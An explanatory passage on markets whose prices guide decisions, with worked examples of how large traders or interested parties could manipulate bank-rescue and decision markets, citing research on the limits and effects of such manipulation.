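| Traders | Market forecast | Actual probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 74.5% | 10.5 points |
| 2 | 75.5% | 71.6% | 3.8 points |
| 10 | 70.9% | 70.3% | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 70.1% | 70.0% | 0.06 points |

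If one trader has half the capital and the rest belongs to very small traders, the large trader forecasts 74.5% and the small ones 70.8%. The market forecast is 72.6%, but the event's probability is 70.8%, as the small traders forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that people might prefer to read the small traders' forecasts. But if everyone did so, the outcome would no longer depend on the average, so the model would not apply.

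If there are several fixed points, the result doesn't determine which one the market approaches. Oesterheld and colleagues also don't investigate when an equilibrium exists. Small traders can't create an equilibrium for a bank with a sharp rescue trigger.

A large trader in an ordinary market can also profit by changing the chance of the event instead of correcting the price. Suppose the regulator follows the gradual rule, the bank's shares trade at $75, and a trader owns 1,000 tickets that each pay $1 if there is a rescue. The trader sells 20 shares at an average of $73.50, which pushes the price down to $72. The chance of a rescue rises from 50% to 80%, so the tickets gain $300 in expected value. The shares are now worth $84 on average, $12 more than their price. Selling 20 of them therefore cost the trader $210, leaving a profit of $90.

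Other traders can profit by buying the underpriced shares. If they push the price back to $75 before the regulator acts, the manipulator loses $30. The scheme therefore works only if the other traders lack the money or time to correct the price.

*Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that a regulator who reacts to prices can also reduce speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. A speculator who discovers that a bank is weak would normally sell its shares. But if selling makes a rescue more likely, it raises the value of the shares the speculator has just sold.

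### Markets that choose between options

In a *decision market*, traders forecast the result of each option separately, as the experts did for the hospital's treatments, and the decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose an option. The market cancels bets on rejected options because nobody finds out what they would have led to. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that misleading forecasts about rejected options can therefore cost traders nothing. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that experts can benefit from manipulating such markets.

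Suppose a company will choose whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success, and pays traders for improving the forecast of the chosen project. The market correctly gives project A an 80% chance, but gives project B a 10% chance when its true chance is 70%. A trader who knows this and only raises B to 70% earns nothing, because the company still chooses A. If the trader also lowers A to 65%, the company chooses B, the worse project, and pays the trader for reducing the expected squared error of B's forecast by 0.6², or 0.36. The trader loses nothing on the false forecast for A, because the market cancels bets on the project that isn't chosen.

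Another informed trader could raise A back to 80% and earn a small reward of 0.15², or 0.0225, so the manipulation works only if the manipulator trades last or no other informed trader is in the market.

Someone who cares about the decision itself, such as project B's manager, has a stronger incentive to manipulate the market and might accept a loss there to influence the decision. Chen, Gao and colleagues study such traders in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*. Their presence can make other traders distrust the market.

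Davis and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which even a sizable number of manipulators struggled to move prices in the direction they wanted. But a market can lose its usefulness even if manipulation fails. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers used too little of the information in prices when manipulators were in the market. Suspicion of manipulation led managers to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the price.
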